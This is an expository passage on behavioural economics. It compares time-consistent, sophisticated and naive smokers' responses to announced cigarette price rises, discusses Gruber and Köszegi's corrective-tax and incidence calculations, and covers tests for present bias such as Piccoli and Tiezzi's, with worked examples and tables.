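The term with z is the incentive to smoke more while the price is low, since a higher price next period raises smoking now if next period's μ stays the same. The term with q is the effect of craving, through which a lower μ next period lowers μ now. Smoking falls before the price rises whenever q is larger than z.

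For a time-consistent smoker, z is D and q is D(1 + λ), so q exceeds z exactly when λ is positive, meaning the good is addictive in Becker and Murphy's sense. The rational-addiction tests relied on this relation between addiction and early response, and it is correct in the rational-addiction model. With present bias, the good must be a little more addictive for q to exceed z.

### What else the sophisticated smoker considers

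A sophisticated smoker has reasons for smoking more or less that the other two types of smoker don't have. Gruber and Köszegi identify these reasons by subtracting the naive smoker's condition from the sophisticated smoker's and sorting the remaining terms into three effects.

The pessimism effect makes a sophisticated smoker smoke more today. She expects to smoke more next period than she would like. Because of craving, a larger stock of past smoking hurts her less when she smokes heavily, so expecting to smoke heavily makes today's cigarette seem less harmful. A naive smoker expects to smoke close to the amount she would like next period, so she lacks this reason to smoke more today.

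The incentive effect makes her smoke less. Next period's self will smoke too much by today's standards, and smoking less now would weaken that self's craving by reducing the stock. This effect is the term (1 − β)λM(t+1) in the condition above. It grows with λ because today's self has more influence over future smoking when smoking responds more strongly to the stock.

Damage control also makes her smoke less. With a smaller stock, next period's smoking is less of a mistake because it is closer to what she ought to do. This adds a further (1 − β)M(t+1) to the comparison, and it would make her smoke less even if λ were zero and she had no influence over how much she smoked later.

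Gruber and Köszegi give the example of a person who must choose tomorrow between writing a paper and playing basketball. Today he wants to write the paper, but he knows he will want to play tomorrow. He can make sure he has nobody to play with (incentive), start the paper today so that less depends on tomorrow (damage control), or give in and practise his jump shot so that he at least enjoys the game (pessimism). O'Donoghue and Rabin had already described the pessimism and incentive effects in their model of addiction.

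When a permanent rise in cigarette prices is announced, the sophisticated smoker knows that her later selves will smoke less even if she does nothing to restrain them. She has less reason to be pessimistic about her future smoking, which strengthens the case for cutting back now. But she also has less need to restrain her later selves or limit the damage they do, which weakens it. On balance, she still cuts back before the rise unless her present bias is extreme or the good is only mildly addictive.

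### The size of each response

The table shows how much each type of smoker immediately changes her smoking when she learns that the price will rise permanently by one unit. The formulas are Gruber and Köszegi's, rewritten in the notation used here. In each row, λ and m are the values for that type of smoker, with m = (r + k)/(1 + λ). L is the λ that a naive smoker would have if her β were 1.

| Smoker | Rise due now | Rise due next period | Rise due in two periods |
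|---|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent | −(1 − D) / [m(1 − D(1 + λ))] | −Dλ / [m(1 − D(1 + λ))] | D(1 + λ) times the response to a rise due next period |
| Sophisticated | −(1 − z) / [m(1 − q)] | −(q − z) / [m(1 − q)] | q times the response to a rise due next period |
| Naive | −[1 + βDL / (1 − D(1 + L))] / m | −[βDL / (1 − D(1 + L))] / m | D(1 + L) times the response to a rise due next period |

For every type, the response to a price rise due now is larger by 1/m than the response to one due next period. This difference is the effect of paying the higher price today. Beyond the next period, each further period of notice shrinks the response by the same factor.

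In the naive smoker's row, the early response has the same sign as L, and β changes only its size. She therefore cuts back early in exactly the cases where a time-consistent person with her tastes would. She mistakenly expects to respond to the higher price as a time-consistent smoker does, and she prepares for that response.

### Two smokers who respond alike

The two models can make identical predictions about the evidence that the usual tests examine, as an example with two smokers shows. Both smokers have k = 1, r = 0.5 and d = 0.5. Consumer A is sophisticated and present-biased, with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95. Consumer B is time-consistent but less patient, with δ of about 0.831, and her harm grows slightly more slowly with the stock.

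| | Consumer A | Consumer B |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias, β | 0.7 | 1 (none) |
| Discount factor, δ | 0.95 | 0.831 |
| Growth of harm, h | 0.300 | 0.295 |
| Response to the stock, λ | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| Price rise due now | −1.48 | −1.48 |
| Price rise due next period | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Price rise due in two periods | −0.348 | −0.306 |

For A, D is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. Solving for λ gives 0.474, so m = 1.5/1.474 = 1.017. Then z = 0.475 × 1.142 = 0.543 and q = 0.475 × 1.492/1.017 = 0.697. Putting these into the table gives −0.457/(1.017 × 0.303) = −1.48 for a rise due now and −0.154/(1.017 × 0.303) = −0.50 for one due next period. Multiplying the unrounded second figure by 0.697 gives −0.348.

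For B, D is 0.415 and D(1 + λ) is 0.612. Her response to an immediate price rise is −0.585/(1.017 × 0.388) = −1.48, and her response to a rise due next period is −0.50, both the same as A's. But each further period of notice multiplies her response by 0.612, compared with 0.697 for A, so her response to a rise due in two periods is −0.306.

When the price rise is one period away, craving alone would lower A's smoking by 1.03, but today's low price raises it by 0.53. For B, craving alone would lower smoking by 0.91, but the low price raises it by 0.41. Both smokers therefore cut back by 0.50, and an observer sees only this net fall.

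The match does not depend on a special choice of numbers for A, because B has two features to adjust, δ and h. Once r and k are fixed, giving B the same λ as A also gives her the same m, and therefore the same difference between the responses to a price rise due now and one due next period. One more adjustment, to match the ratio between the two responses, makes both equal to A's. The constants g and e don't affect the responses, so they can be chosen to make A and B smoke the same amount at the start.

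Watching the two smokers for longer after a price rise announced one period ahead would not tell them apart. They have the same λ and d, so their stocks and their smoking move together once the price has changed. If the price goes up by one unit next period, both smoke 0.50 less today, 1.60 less next period and 1.92 less the period after that, and both end up smoking 2.82 less. They also respond identically to a sudden permanent rise. B's behaviour differs from A's only when the news comes at least two periods ahead.

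The difference then is 0.042, or about 12 percent of A's response. That is far too small to detect in the enacted-tax data, where the standard error was about 40 percent of the whole early fall in smoking.

Rejecting B as too impatient to be believable requires an outside judgement about how patient people are, because any evidence against B in the record of smoking and prices applies equally to A. If a period is a month, B's discount factor of 0.831 means that she gives well-being a year away only about 11 percent of the weight of well-being today. A's long-run discount factor of 0.95 gives it 54 percent before multiplying by β, and that is also fairly impatient. If a period is a year, B's discount rate is about 20 percent, which is high but not absurd.

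### What present bias does to the early response

Present bias makes people cut back less before a price rise. If A had no present bias but kept everything else, including her δ of 0.95, her response to a rise due next period would be −0.71 instead of −0.50. But a lower δ also weakens the early response, so an observer who assumed that A was time-consistent would infer from her behaviour that her discount factor was 0.83. A small early response is therefore not evidence of present bias unless the observer already knows how patient the smoker is in the long run.

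Naivety makes hardly any difference in this case. A naive smoker with A's tastes and discounting also has a λ of 0.474. Both smokers' responses are −1.48 to a price rise due now and −0.50 to one due next period. For a rise due in two periods, the naive smoker's response is −0.346 and A's is −0.348.

### Weakly addictive goods

The argument requires the good to be addictive enough, and for a smoker with present bias this means more than a positive λ. From the condition that q must exceed z, a sophisticated smoker cuts back early only if

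λ[k + r(2β − 1) + k(1 − β)λ] > (1 − β)r.

When β = 1, the right-hand side is zero, so any positive λ is enough. When r = 0.5 and k = 1, λ must be above about 0.12 if β = 0.7 and above about 0.04 if β = 0.9.

Below that level, a present-biased smoker smokes more before a price rise, which is the opposite of the response used as evidence in the test. Suppose the harm to A grew much faster with the stock, with h at 1.65 instead of 0.30. Her λ would then be about 0.1, so the good would still be addictive by the usual definition, but she would smoke slightly more today (0.012) on news of a price rise next period. A time-consistent smoker with the same λ and a δ of 0.95 would smoke 0.073 less.

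The good must also be more addictive for naive smokers to cut back early, but for a slightly different reason. A naive smoker cuts back early only if L is positive, and her own λ can be positive even when L is not.

For some goods, the direction of the early response could in principle separate the two models. If people consumed more of a mildly addictive good just before a price rise, and the researcher could be sure that they were not stocking up, this would be evidence against time consistency. Cigarettes are a poor candidate for this test because Gruber and Köszegi judge from physiological and empirical evidence that λ is fairly high for smoking, and in their data smoking fell before the tax rose.

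### Very strong present bias

When β is very low, the sophisticated smoker's behavior can become what Gruber and Köszegi call "violent". A permanent price rise will discourage her later selves from smoking, so she has much less need to control them and may smoke far more now. In the equation for μ, this can happen when q is greater than 1. A price change would then have a larger effect today the further away it was, and tiny changes could produce enormous reactions, possibly in the wrong direction.

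This is more likely when the stock lasts longer. For A, even a β close to zero would leave q at about 0.71, because half of her stock wears off each period. If only a fifth wore off, q would approach 1.14 as β approached zero. Gruber and Köszegi exclude such cases by assuming that δ(1 − d)(1 + λ), which is 0.70 for A, is below 1. This assumption holds if β is close enough to 1. They think milder versions of the same behaviour are realistic, and give the example of people who drink heavily just before starting an important job because they know they will have to stop once it begins.

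The proof that λ converges also requires β to be at least one half. Below that, the smoker might swing between binges and abrupt cuts, though Gruber and Köszegi suspect that this would be unusual. They argue that the restriction is reasonable for smoking. Experiments with small rewards suggest discount rates of 10 to 30 percent a week, which would put β at 0.7 or higher if the period is a week. Because these experiments did not involve cigarettes, they support the assumption only loosely. Still, the early fall in smoking occurs over most of the range of β that economists have used.

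### Smokers who must either smoke or quit

So far the smoker can cut down by any amount. O'Donoghue and Rabin instead let her choose each period only between smoking ("hitting") and abstaining ("refraining"). In their 1997 version, a person is hooked if she smoked in the previous period, and one period without cigarettes ends the addiction. Gruber and Köszegi added prices to this model and found that nobody, whether time-consistent, sophisticated or naive, quits before a price rise takes effect.

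Suppose, for example, that smoking gives a person 4 units of utility, net of the price of cigarettes. If she smoked last period, she loses 4 to poor health, and a further 5 to withdrawal if she now abstains. She is time-consistent, with a discount factor of δ = 0.9. Once she is hooked, smoking gives her 4 − 4 = 0 each period, while quitting gives her −4 − 5 = −9 once and 0 afterwards, so she smokes. If the price rises by 2, smoking gives her −2 each period, a discounted total of −20 if she smokes forever, so she would rather quit.

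Suppose she hears about the rise one period early. If she quits at once, she loses 9 today. If she smokes for one more period at the old price and then quits, she gets 0 today and loses 9 next period, which counts as a loss of 8.1 today, so she waits. In this version of the model, quitting one period later is better than quitting at once exactly when smoking forever at the old price is better than quitting at once. Any time-consistent person who was smoking before the news will therefore continue until the price changes. With β = 0.7, waiting is even more attractive, because the later loss of 9 counts as only 5.67 today.

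In the continuous model, cutting down a little today makes it easier to cut down further tomorrow. Here, quitting is a single unpleasant step that is equally hard whenever the smoker takes it, so she gains nothing by quitting early. This result depends on the assumptions that a person cannot cut down gradually and that the addiction vanishes after a single period. Gruber and Köszegi note that if the addiction fades more slowly, new smokers have a reason to quit early, since another period of smoking would leave them more addicted. Established smokers whose addiction has stopped growing still gain nothing by quitting early.

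O'Donoghue and Rabin later dropped the second assumption. In *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences*, the person still either smokes or abstains, but her level of addiction fades gradually. Future prices now affect how both time-consistent and naive people smoke today. The effect is much smaller for naive people, because they underestimate how much they will smoke later and so how much the price will matter to them. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that this smaller effect could explain why temporary and permanent price changes seem to have similar effects on smoking in the rational-addiction studies. A time-consistent smoker would need an absurdly high discount rate to respond so similarly to both, but a smoker with a modest present bias she does not recognise could do so with an ordinary long-run discount rate.

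The claim that nobody quits early therefore applies to the 1997 version, but not to every model in which people must either smoke or abstain. Nor does it make the price test evidence for time consistency. In the 1997 version, no type of smoker responds early, so the fall in smoking that Gruber and Köszegi observed before tax rises is evidence against the all-or-nothing choice and the one-period addiction, and is equally strong whichever way people discount.

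### Which game the sophisticated smoker is playing

There is also doubt about which solution to use for the sophisticated smoker's game against her later selves, since the game can have more than one if her life has no fixed end. O'Donoghue and Rabin choose the solution reached by solving the game for a finite life and then making that life longer and longer. Under some conditions, this solution implies that sophisticated people become addicted when naive people would not, because the sophisticated people see addiction as inevitable and give up. López (2006), in *Addiction and Self-Control*, argues that this result comes from the choice of solution. He finds other solutions that are better for the person, in which knowing her own weakness protects her from addiction. Since all the players are the same individual at different times, he sees no reason for them to settle on a worse one.

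López discusses the model in which people either smoke or abstain, and he treats cigarettes as free, so his discussion doesn't cover prices. But Gruber and Köszegi also work backwards from a final period and then move that period further away, so one could also ask whether their sophisticated smoker could sustain a better arrangement with her later selves. If she could, her response to a coming price rise might differ from the one in the table. This doubt doesn't apply to the naive smoker, who believes that her later selves will want what she wants and so sees no strategic conflict with them. With A's tastes and discounting, she cuts back before the price rise by almost exactly as much as A does.

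## 2001 to 2004: the same demand, different taxes

Consumer A is present-biased and consumer B is merely impatient. They respond identically to a price rise due now or next period, but the two models imply different taxes for them. In the rational addiction model, B has already weighed the harm to her own health, so a tax should cover only the harm she does to other people (an externality). A gives too little weight to the harm she does to her future self (an internality), and Gruber and Köszegi argued that a tax should correct this too. Their formula gives B no extra tax, but once A's smoking has settled down, it gives her an extra tax of about 20 percent of the future harm from each cigarette.

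### Harm to other people

American cigarette taxes were already high enough if judged only by the harm smokers do to other people. Gruber and Köszegi cite a Congressional Research Service estimate that smokers cost other people about 33 cents a pack, at a time when state and federal taxes averaged 65 cents. The estimate is low because smokers die early, which saves money on pensions and nursing homes. Viscusi (1995), in *Cigarette Taxation and the Social Consequences of Smoking*, calculated that these savings exceed the extra spending on medical care and life insurance. He considered the cost of second-hand smoke highly uncertain and possibly large, but still found that taxes exceeded the net cost to others.

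Other estimates add 19 to 70 cents a pack for second-hand smoke and 42 to 72 cents for the long-run costs of low birth weight. Much of this harm falls on the smoker's own family. Gruber notes in the magazine Regulation (2002) that many economists would not call harm to the family external, because a smoker should already take her family into account.

### A tax on harm to oneself

Gruber and Köszegi consider a government that sets one permanent cigarette tax and pays the revenue back to smokers as a fixed sum. Let H be the future harm, in dollars, that one more pack does to the smoker. It discounts later harm by δ but not by β, and each unit of the addictive stock does the same amount of harm. For a sophisticated smoker, the best tax is

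(1 − β)H · [1 − D(1 + λ)] / [1 − D(1 + (1 − β)λ)].

As before, D is δ(1 − d), the discounted share of the stock that survives one period, and λ is the response of smoking to the stock.

The smoker would be best off in the long run if she stopped at the pack whose immediate pleasure, minus its untaxed price, equals the harm H. If she counted only βH of that harm, she would smoke too much, and a tax of (1 − β)H would add the uncounted part to the price. With β = 0.9 and H = $30.45, that tax would be $3.05.

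A sophisticated smoker needs a lower tax than this, because she already smokes less than βH alone would lead her to, in order to restrain her later selves. With δ = 1, d = 0.6 and λ = 0.7, she acts as if the pack would do her $28.75 of harm, compared with a βH of $27.41. The tax has to make up the remaining $1.70.

She still holds back in this way when the tax is optimal. Her later selves then smoke the right amount given the pre-tax price of cigarettes. But each self treats the tax as a real cost of smoking, because her payment from the government does not depend on how much she smokes, so her later selves' smoking looks excessive to her at the taxed price. She has more reason to restrain them the more strongly they will respond to the stock. The optimal tax is therefore lower for an addictive good than for an equally harmful one that is not addictive.

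### From the formula to dollars

Gruber and Köszegi counted only early death when they estimated H. They took the midpoint of a range from a review of earlier studies, which valued a worker's life at $3 million to $7 million in 1990 dollars, and converted it to $6.4 million, apparently in dollars of about 1999. With a discount rate of 4 percent, an extra year at the end of a smoker's life is worth $99,110. Smokers die 6.1 years early on average, and dividing this loss among the packs they smoke gives $30.45 a pack, around 100 times the usual estimates of the harm to others.

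This figure is too low in one respect, because it leaves out illness before death. It also includes the whole difference in lifespan between smokers and non-smokers, some of which may have causes other than smoking. Smokers accept about half as much extra pay for dangerous work as non-smokers do, so they may value their lives less, in which case H is too high. But present-biased workers would also accept too little extra pay for risk, so their wages may understate how much they value their lives in the long run.

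Gruber and Köszegi set β at 0.9 and δ at 1, using monthly periods. They considered this a modest bias because most experiments imply monthly discount rates well above 10 percent. They could not determine d or λ, so they calculated the tax per pack for a range of values.

| | d = 0.5 | d = 0.6 | d = 0.7 | d = 0.8 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.9 | $0.33 | $1.30 | $1.95 | $2.41 | $2.76 |
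| λ = 0.7 | $0.98 | $1.70 | $2.19 | $2.56 | $2.83 |
| λ = 0.5 | $1.60 | $2.10 | $2.44 | $2.70 | $2.89 |

Past tax rises help narrow the range. If the stock fades slowly and smoking responds strongly to it, people keep cutting down long after a price rise. In the model, the fall in smoking over the second six months is [(1 − d)(1 + λ)]⁶ times the fall over the first six. This ratio is 0.74 for the 33-cent tax in the table and 0.38 for the 98-cent tax, but it was about 0.13 in the data. Gruber and Köszegi therefore ruled out the lowest figure and concluded that the tax should be at least about a dollar. The observed ratio implies a tax of roughly $1.50 to $1.75 for λ between 0.5 and 0.9, though a ratio of two small changes is likely to be imprecise.

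This evidence helps estimate d and λ, but not β. A time-consistent smoker with the same d and λ would adjust just as quickly, but her internality tax would be zero. The one-dollar floor holds only if β is about 0.9 or lower.

Gruber and Koszegi (2002), in *A Theory of Government Regulation of Addictive Bads*, also tried a more severe bias and revised the harm to $35.64 a pack, in roughly 2001 dollars. With d = 0.6, λ = 0.7 and a long-run discount factor of 0.97 a year, the best tax was $2.00 for β = 0.9 and $9.37 for β = 0.6. Lowering the yearly discount factor to 0.9 roughly halved these taxes, to $1.02 and $4.76, because most of the harm comes at the end of life. All four figures assume that the government can enforce the higher price, but taxes this large might encourage smuggling.

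The same paper found that the government also has a consistency problem. If people expect a high tax next year, they cut back this year. By next year they are less addicted, so the government has less reason to impose the tax and will be tempted to lower it. Smokers who foresee this will not believe the original announcement.

Health economists still use the basic principle. In slides from the International Health Economics Association (IHEA, 2025), the tax for time-inconsistent smokers equals the gap between the true cost of smoking and its benefit. The recommended tax on e-cigarettes is lower because their users ignore less harm.

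### Naive smokers

For a naive smoker, the tax must also make up for her mistaken prediction of how much she will smoke. Gruber and Köszegi therefore expected in 2001 that the best tax for her would be higher than for a sophisticated smoker, and perhaps high enough to end all harmful smoking. They found that a tax that high could never be justified for sophisticated smokers.

In 2002, Gruber and Koszegi were more cautious and did not claim that a naive smoker's best tax must exceed a sophisticated smoker's. If each unit of stock always does the same harm, the naive smoker's best tax is the full (1 − β)H, which is $3.05 in the 2001 calibration and higher than any figure in the table. But in the full model, the stock does more harm when a person smokes little. A naive smoker expects to smoke little in future, so she sees today's cigarette as more harmful and smokes less of her own accord, which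 lowers the tax she needs.

### Whose preferences count

A government that wants to help a present-biased smoker must decide which of her conflicting preferences to serve. Gruber and Köszegi use her long-run preferences, with β set to 1. They argue that she would use these preferences herself if she voted today on a tax starting next month. The tax would affect only future months, and β reduces the weight on all of them equally, so β would not change her vote.

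They also consider using the preferences of the self who is alive when the tax begins. She would want to restrain her later selves but not herself, so she would choose a lower tax. The difference is small when δ is close to 1 and β is well above zero, because her own month is a tiny part of the time the tax covers. Both standards judge later smoking from an earlier self's point of view, so someone who thinks the self holding the cigarette has an equal claim to decide would reject both.

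The case for some tax is less open to this objection, because a small tax can make every self better off. Each self is already smoking the amount she thinks best, so a slight cut does her almost no harm. She gains more from her later selves' cuts, because she thinks they smoke too much. Every self but the first also inherits a smaller stock. Halving a small tax roughly halves the gain but cuts the loss to about a quarter, so the gain exceeds the loss if the tax is small enough. A time-consistent smoker would also lose very little from a small tax if she got her money back, but she would gain nothing from it.

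Gruber and Köszegi doubt that the market could offer a sophisticated smoker a reliable way to restrain herself without the government's help. If one firm sold an injection that made smoking painful, another would have a reason to sell the antidote.

### When a tax helps the person who pays it

Economists usually measure the burden of a small tax by multiplying the price increase by the amount a person buys. They can ignore the change in how much she buys because she was already buying the amount that suited her best. By this measure, cigarette taxes fall mainly on the poor, since cigarettes take 3.2 percent of income in the poorest quarter of American households and 0.4 percent in the richest.

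Gruber and Kőszegi (2004), in *Tax incidence when individuals are time-inconsistent*, showed that this measure fails for a present-biased smoker. She smokes more than is good for her in the long run, so the tax benefits her by making her smoke less. The share of the usual burden that remains is

1 − (1 − β)(H/p)ε(1 − D) / [1 − D(1 + (1 − β)λ)],

where p is the price of a pack and ε is the percentage fall in smoking when the price rises by 1 percent. If the result is negative, she gains from the tax overall.

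Suppose she smokes 10 packs a month at $2 each, and a new tax adds 10 cents a pack. By the usual measure, she loses $1.00 a month. With an ε of 0.66, the average in Gruber and Kőszegi's data, she smokes a third of a pack less. If β = 0.9 and the other values are those behind the $2.00 tax above, each pack she avoids is worth $3.74 to her in the long run. Her gain is about $1.23, so she comes out 23 cents ahead even if she gets none of the revenue back. A time-consistent smoker who cut back by the same amount would lose the dollar. The models therefore differ on whether a tax rise should make smokers happier, which economists have since tried to test with surveys.

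The table gives the 2004 estimates of the burden of a one-dollar tax, as a percentage of income, with a long-run discount factor of 0.97 a year. Negative figures are net gains.

| Income group | Price response, ε | Usual measure | β = 0.9 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest quarter | 1.09 | 1.69 | 0.56 | −3.60 |
| Second quarter | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.21 | −1.62 |
| Third quarter | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.13 | −1.11 |
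| Richest quarter | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.04 | −0.48 |

The poorest group benefits most because it responds most to price. The difference in ε between the poorest and richest quarters is 0.70, a little over twice its standard error, so it is reasonably clear that the poorest respond more, but not how much more. These results are also averages, and a poor smoker who doesn't cut down pays the whole tax and gets no benefit. Smokers may also respond less to price now. *Effect of Cigarette Price and Tax Increases on Smoking in Europe* (2026) cites several studies in which light smokers respond more than heavy ones, and suggests that taxes have lost some of their effect partly because the more responsive smokers have already quit.

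The results also depend on the value assigned to a year of a poor person's life. The 2004 article assumes that this value rises with income, but less than proportionately. In the 2002 version, with β = 0.9, the poorest quarter bears a burden of 1.21 percent if the value is proportional to income, but gains 0.58 percent if it is the same for everyone.

Whether the tax helps the poor also depends on why they smoke more. If β is 0.75 for the poor and 0.9 for the rich, the tax gives the poor a net gain of 2.3 percent of income. If both groups have a β of 0.9 but the poor discount the long run at 15 percent a year and the rich at 3 percent, the tax gives the poor a net loss of 1.1 percent. Either difference would make poor people smoke more, and Gruber and Kőszegi had no evidence about which was real.

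### The case for the rational addiction benchmark

A defender of the rational addiction model can object that these taxes depend on β, which nobody had estimated from the demand for cigarettes. Gruber and Köszegi took β from experiments, many of which involved small rewards, and acknowledged that they had not proved smokers to be time-inconsistent. In 2002 they still called the evidence weak. The defender may add that if a model with β = 1 explains the same response to prices, the government should not override people's choices because of laboratory results about something other than smoking.

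Gruber and Köszegi reply that economists who would tax only external harm also rely on an assumption, that β is 1, which experiments don't support. This is a fair answer to the charge that only one side is guessing, but it doesn't settle which side should bear the burden of proof.

Even firm evidence of time inconsistency would not be enough to justify the tax. Gruber and Köszegi discuss rival models in which temptation is equally strong at any price, or in which a person ignores prices during a craving, so a tax cannot help her. The corrective tax also depends on the market. *Cigarette Taxes with Endogenous Addictiveness* adds a monopolist to the present-bias model. The monopolist's high price reduces sales, which counteracts the excess smoking caused by present bias, so the corrective tax could be positive or negative.

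But the benchmark is also sensitive to even slight present bias, because the harm to smokers is so large. With H at $30.45, δ = 1, d = 0.6 and λ = 0.7, a β of 0.98 justifies an internality tax of 33 cents, as much as the Congressional Research Service's estimate of the harm to everyone else. Showing that present bias is mild is therefore not enough to defend a tax on external harm alone, and the data on early responses to price rises are far too imprecise to rule out a β of 0.98.

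## 2000 to 2023: telling the models apart by consumption and prices

In the 2000 working paper behind their article, Gruber and Köszegi proposed a test for present bias that compares how smokers respond to price rises at different distances in the future. The test needs only records of smoking and prices, but their data were too imprecise for it, and the published article left it out. Silvia Tiezzi, with two different co-authors, later looked for present bias in demand equations for Italy and Russia. The Russian estimates fit time consistency almost perfectly, but they are so imprecise that they fit a strong present bias nearly as well.

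### The test in the working paper

The test assumes that smokers are time-consistent, works out what that implies, and looks for a contradiction. It needs three kinds of permanent price rise: one that smokers don't expect, one they learn about one period ahead, and one they learn about two periods ahead. The test has four steps.

1. Find d and λ. After a surprise rise, smoking falls at once and then keeps falling as the stock shrinks. The fall one period later is 1 + (1 − d)λ times the immediate fall, and the eventual fall is 1/[1 − λ(1 − d)/d] times the immediate fall. Together, the two ratios give d and λ. They hold for every type of smoker, so this step does not depend on how she discounts.
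2. Infer δ. Let R be the fall in smoking on news of a rise due next period, divided by the immediate fall after a surprise rise. For a time-consistent smoker, R = D/(1 − D) times λ, so δ = R/[(1 − d)(λ + R)].
3. Predict how the response fades. For a time-consistent smoker, the response to a rise two periods away is (1 − d)δ(1 + λ) times the response to a rise one period away.
4. Compare the prediction with the ratio in the data. If the ratio in the data is larger, the smoker is present-biased.

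The table applies these steps to consumer A, who is present-biased, and consumer B, the less patient but time-consistent smoker. B responds to price rises due now or next period in the same way as A.

| | Consumer A | Consumer B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall one period after a surprise rise ÷ immediate fall | 1.237 | 1.237 |
| Eventual fall ÷ immediate fall | 1.902 | 1.902 |
| Inferred d | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Inferred λ | 0.474 | 0.474 |
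| R | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Inferred δ | 0.831 | 0.831 |
| Predicted ratio, two periods to one | 0.612 | 0.612 |
| Actual ratio, two periods to one | 0.697 | 0.612 |

The observer infers B's δ correctly and predicts her response correctly. A's true δ is 0.95, but the observer thinks she is impatient and expects her response to be much weaker the further away the price rise is. Her response weakens more slowly than that, because β reduces the weight on all future periods by the same proportion and leaves her fairly patient when she compares one future period with the next.

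Gruber and Köszegi prove that present bias pushes the ratio in this direction for both naive and sophisticated smokers. For sophisticated smokers, they rely on the assumption that rules out "violent" reactions to price changes. They add that the approach should work for other forms of hyperbolic discounting, though they prove this only for the quasi-hyperbolic form.

The test also depends on smokers hearing about a price rise as soon as the government announces it. Suppose everyone is like B, but a fifth of smokers learn of a rise only when they have to pay it. The average response to an announced rise is then a fifth smaller at both distances. The ratio of the two-period response to the one-period response stays at 0.612, but R drops to 0.270, the inferred δ to 0.725 and the predicted ratio to 0.534. Time-consistent smokers would look almost as present-biased as A because some of them heard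 about the rise late. A researcher would therefore need to know how many smokers had heard about the tax, as well as how they responded.

### Detecting present bias without measuring it

Gruber and Köszegi also suggest that responses to price changes at different distances in the future could in principle reveal β and δ. In their quadratic model, this requires a further assumption about tastes.

A sophisticated smoker with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.991 can respond exactly as A does to a price change at any distance, even though A has β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95. This happens if she has a stronger craving than A (r = 0.719), pleasure that tails off more slowly (k = 0.781) and harm that grows faster (h = 1.056), with d still at 0.5. Her λ is then 0.474, the same as A's, and so are m, z and q, the quantities that determine her responses to prices. No record of smoking and prices would therefore show which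 of them had produced it.

Other combinations also fit A's responses. If utility must be concave and δ cannot exceed 1, β can be anywhere from about 0.69 to 0.82. The test could show that A is present-biased and so reject the rational addiction model. But the uncounted share of the harm, 1 − β, could be anywhere from about 18 to 31 percent, which matters for setting a tax.

### Why the data were not precise enough

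Gruber and Köszegi pooled all the months between the vote and the tax, but their estimate of the early fall in smoking was still only 2.3 times its standard error. The test requires separate estimates for one and two periods of notice, and these were too imprecise to compare. Of the 28 tax rises between 1989 and 1996 that left at least one full month between the vote and the tax, only 17 left two or more.

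If a study measured A's response to a rise two periods away with the same relative precision as the pooled estimate, the standard error would be about 0.15, while the gap between A and B is 0.042. If precision improves with the square root of the number of tax rises, the study would need about 50 times as many rises to make the gap twice the standard error. The true number would be higher, because this calculation treats the predicted response as known exactly.

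The prediction would itself have been very uncertain. Its first step depends on how much further smoking falls after a tax has taken effect. In the regression with state and month effects, the coefficient on the tax in force two months earlier was −0.118, with a standard error of 0.180. This estimate is compatible with no further fall and with a fall several times larger, so it constrains (1 − d)λ only weakly.

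More data of the same kind would solve this problem, though it would not separate β from δ. Monthly records of smoking from many countries, each with its own tax rises, might be enough. But the tax rises would have to be announced far enough ahead, and researchers would still have to allow for smokers who did not hear about them.

### Dividing one response by another

Becker and colleagues had found δ more simply, by dividing the coefficient on next year's consumption by the coefficient on last year's. Their 1994 estimates imply a δ of 0.32, or a discount rate of about 210 percent a year.

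Other studies gave very different answers. Piccoli and Tiezzi (2021), in *Rational addiction and time-consistency*, calculate a δ of about 0.52 from Chaloupka's 1991 estimates, which implies a discount rate of 93 percent a year, and a δ of 1.01 from a 1990 version of the study by Becker and colleagues, which implies a slightly negative rate. The data all come from American cigarette smokers in roughly the same decades, so the differences probably reflect the method more than the smokers' patience.

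Gruber and Köszegi show that applying the same shortcut to price changes, by dividing the response to a future price rise by the response to a past one, does not generally give δ, even for a time-consistent smoker. Each coefficient in the 1994 equation gives the effect of a change in one neighbouring year's consumption while the other stays fixed. A permanent price rise changes consumption in every later year, and a smoker who looks ahead responds to all of those changes at once.

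B smokes 0.50 less when she learns that the price will rise next period. One period after a surprise rise, she smokes 1.83 less. The ratio of the first drop to the second is 0.27, although her δ is 0.83. The ratio is also 0.27 for A, whose δ is 0.95.

The shortcut does work for B if each price rise lasts only one period. Her response to a rise next period is 0.197 times her response to a rise now, and for a rise last period the figure is 0.237. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.83, the correct value. For A, the same calculation gives 0.65, which is neither her δ nor her βδ (0.665).

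An announced one-period price rise would also help to tell the two smokers apart. A would smoke 0.15 less on hearing that one is due next period, and B would smoke 0.19 less. They differ because they also learn that the price will be low again two periods from now. But the gap is the same 0.042 as before, and such announcements are rare. In Gruber and Köszegi's full sample of state tax changes, governments announced only one as temporary.

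### Two estimates of the same discount factor

The equation that most researchers estimate assumes that last year's smoking makes up the whole of the addictive stock. If some of the older stock survives, last year's and next year's prices enter the equation as well. For a time-consistent smoker it becomes

C(t) = constant + θC(t−1) + δθC(t+1) − ψ[1 + (1 − d)²δ]P(t) + ψ(1 − d)P(t−1) + ψ(1 − d)δP(t+1),

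where ψ is a positive number. Piccoli and Tiezzi call this the general specification and know of only three earlier studies that had estimated it.

The coefficient on last year's price is positive because the equation holds last year's smoking fixed. Someone who smoked 15 cigarettes a day last year at a high price must have had a stronger craving than someone who smoked 15 at a low price, and some of that craving remains this year.

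This equation contains δ twice. Dividing the coefficient on next year's consumption by the coefficient on last year's gives δ, and so does dividing the coefficient on next year's price by the coefficient on last year's. If smokers are time-consistent, the two values should be equal.

Piccoli and Tiezzi worked out what happens if smokers are naive and present-biased. In their version, the price coefficients still give δ, but the consumption coefficients give

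δ(βr + k)/(r + k),

in the notation used here. This is smaller than δ whenever β is below 1. They therefore test whether the two ratios are equal.

Their derivation removes the unobserved stock by combining the smoker's decisions in neighbouring years as if she expected the same future in both. This assumption fails for a naive smoker, who each year plans to cut down from the next year on, then revises the plan when that year arrives.

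The test survives this problem, as one can see from Gruber and Köszegi's solution. A sophisticated smoker's consumption is a(t) = λS(t) + μ(t), and μ(t) depends on prices and on μ(t+1) through m, z and q. Replacing μ with a − λS and then eliminating the stock gives

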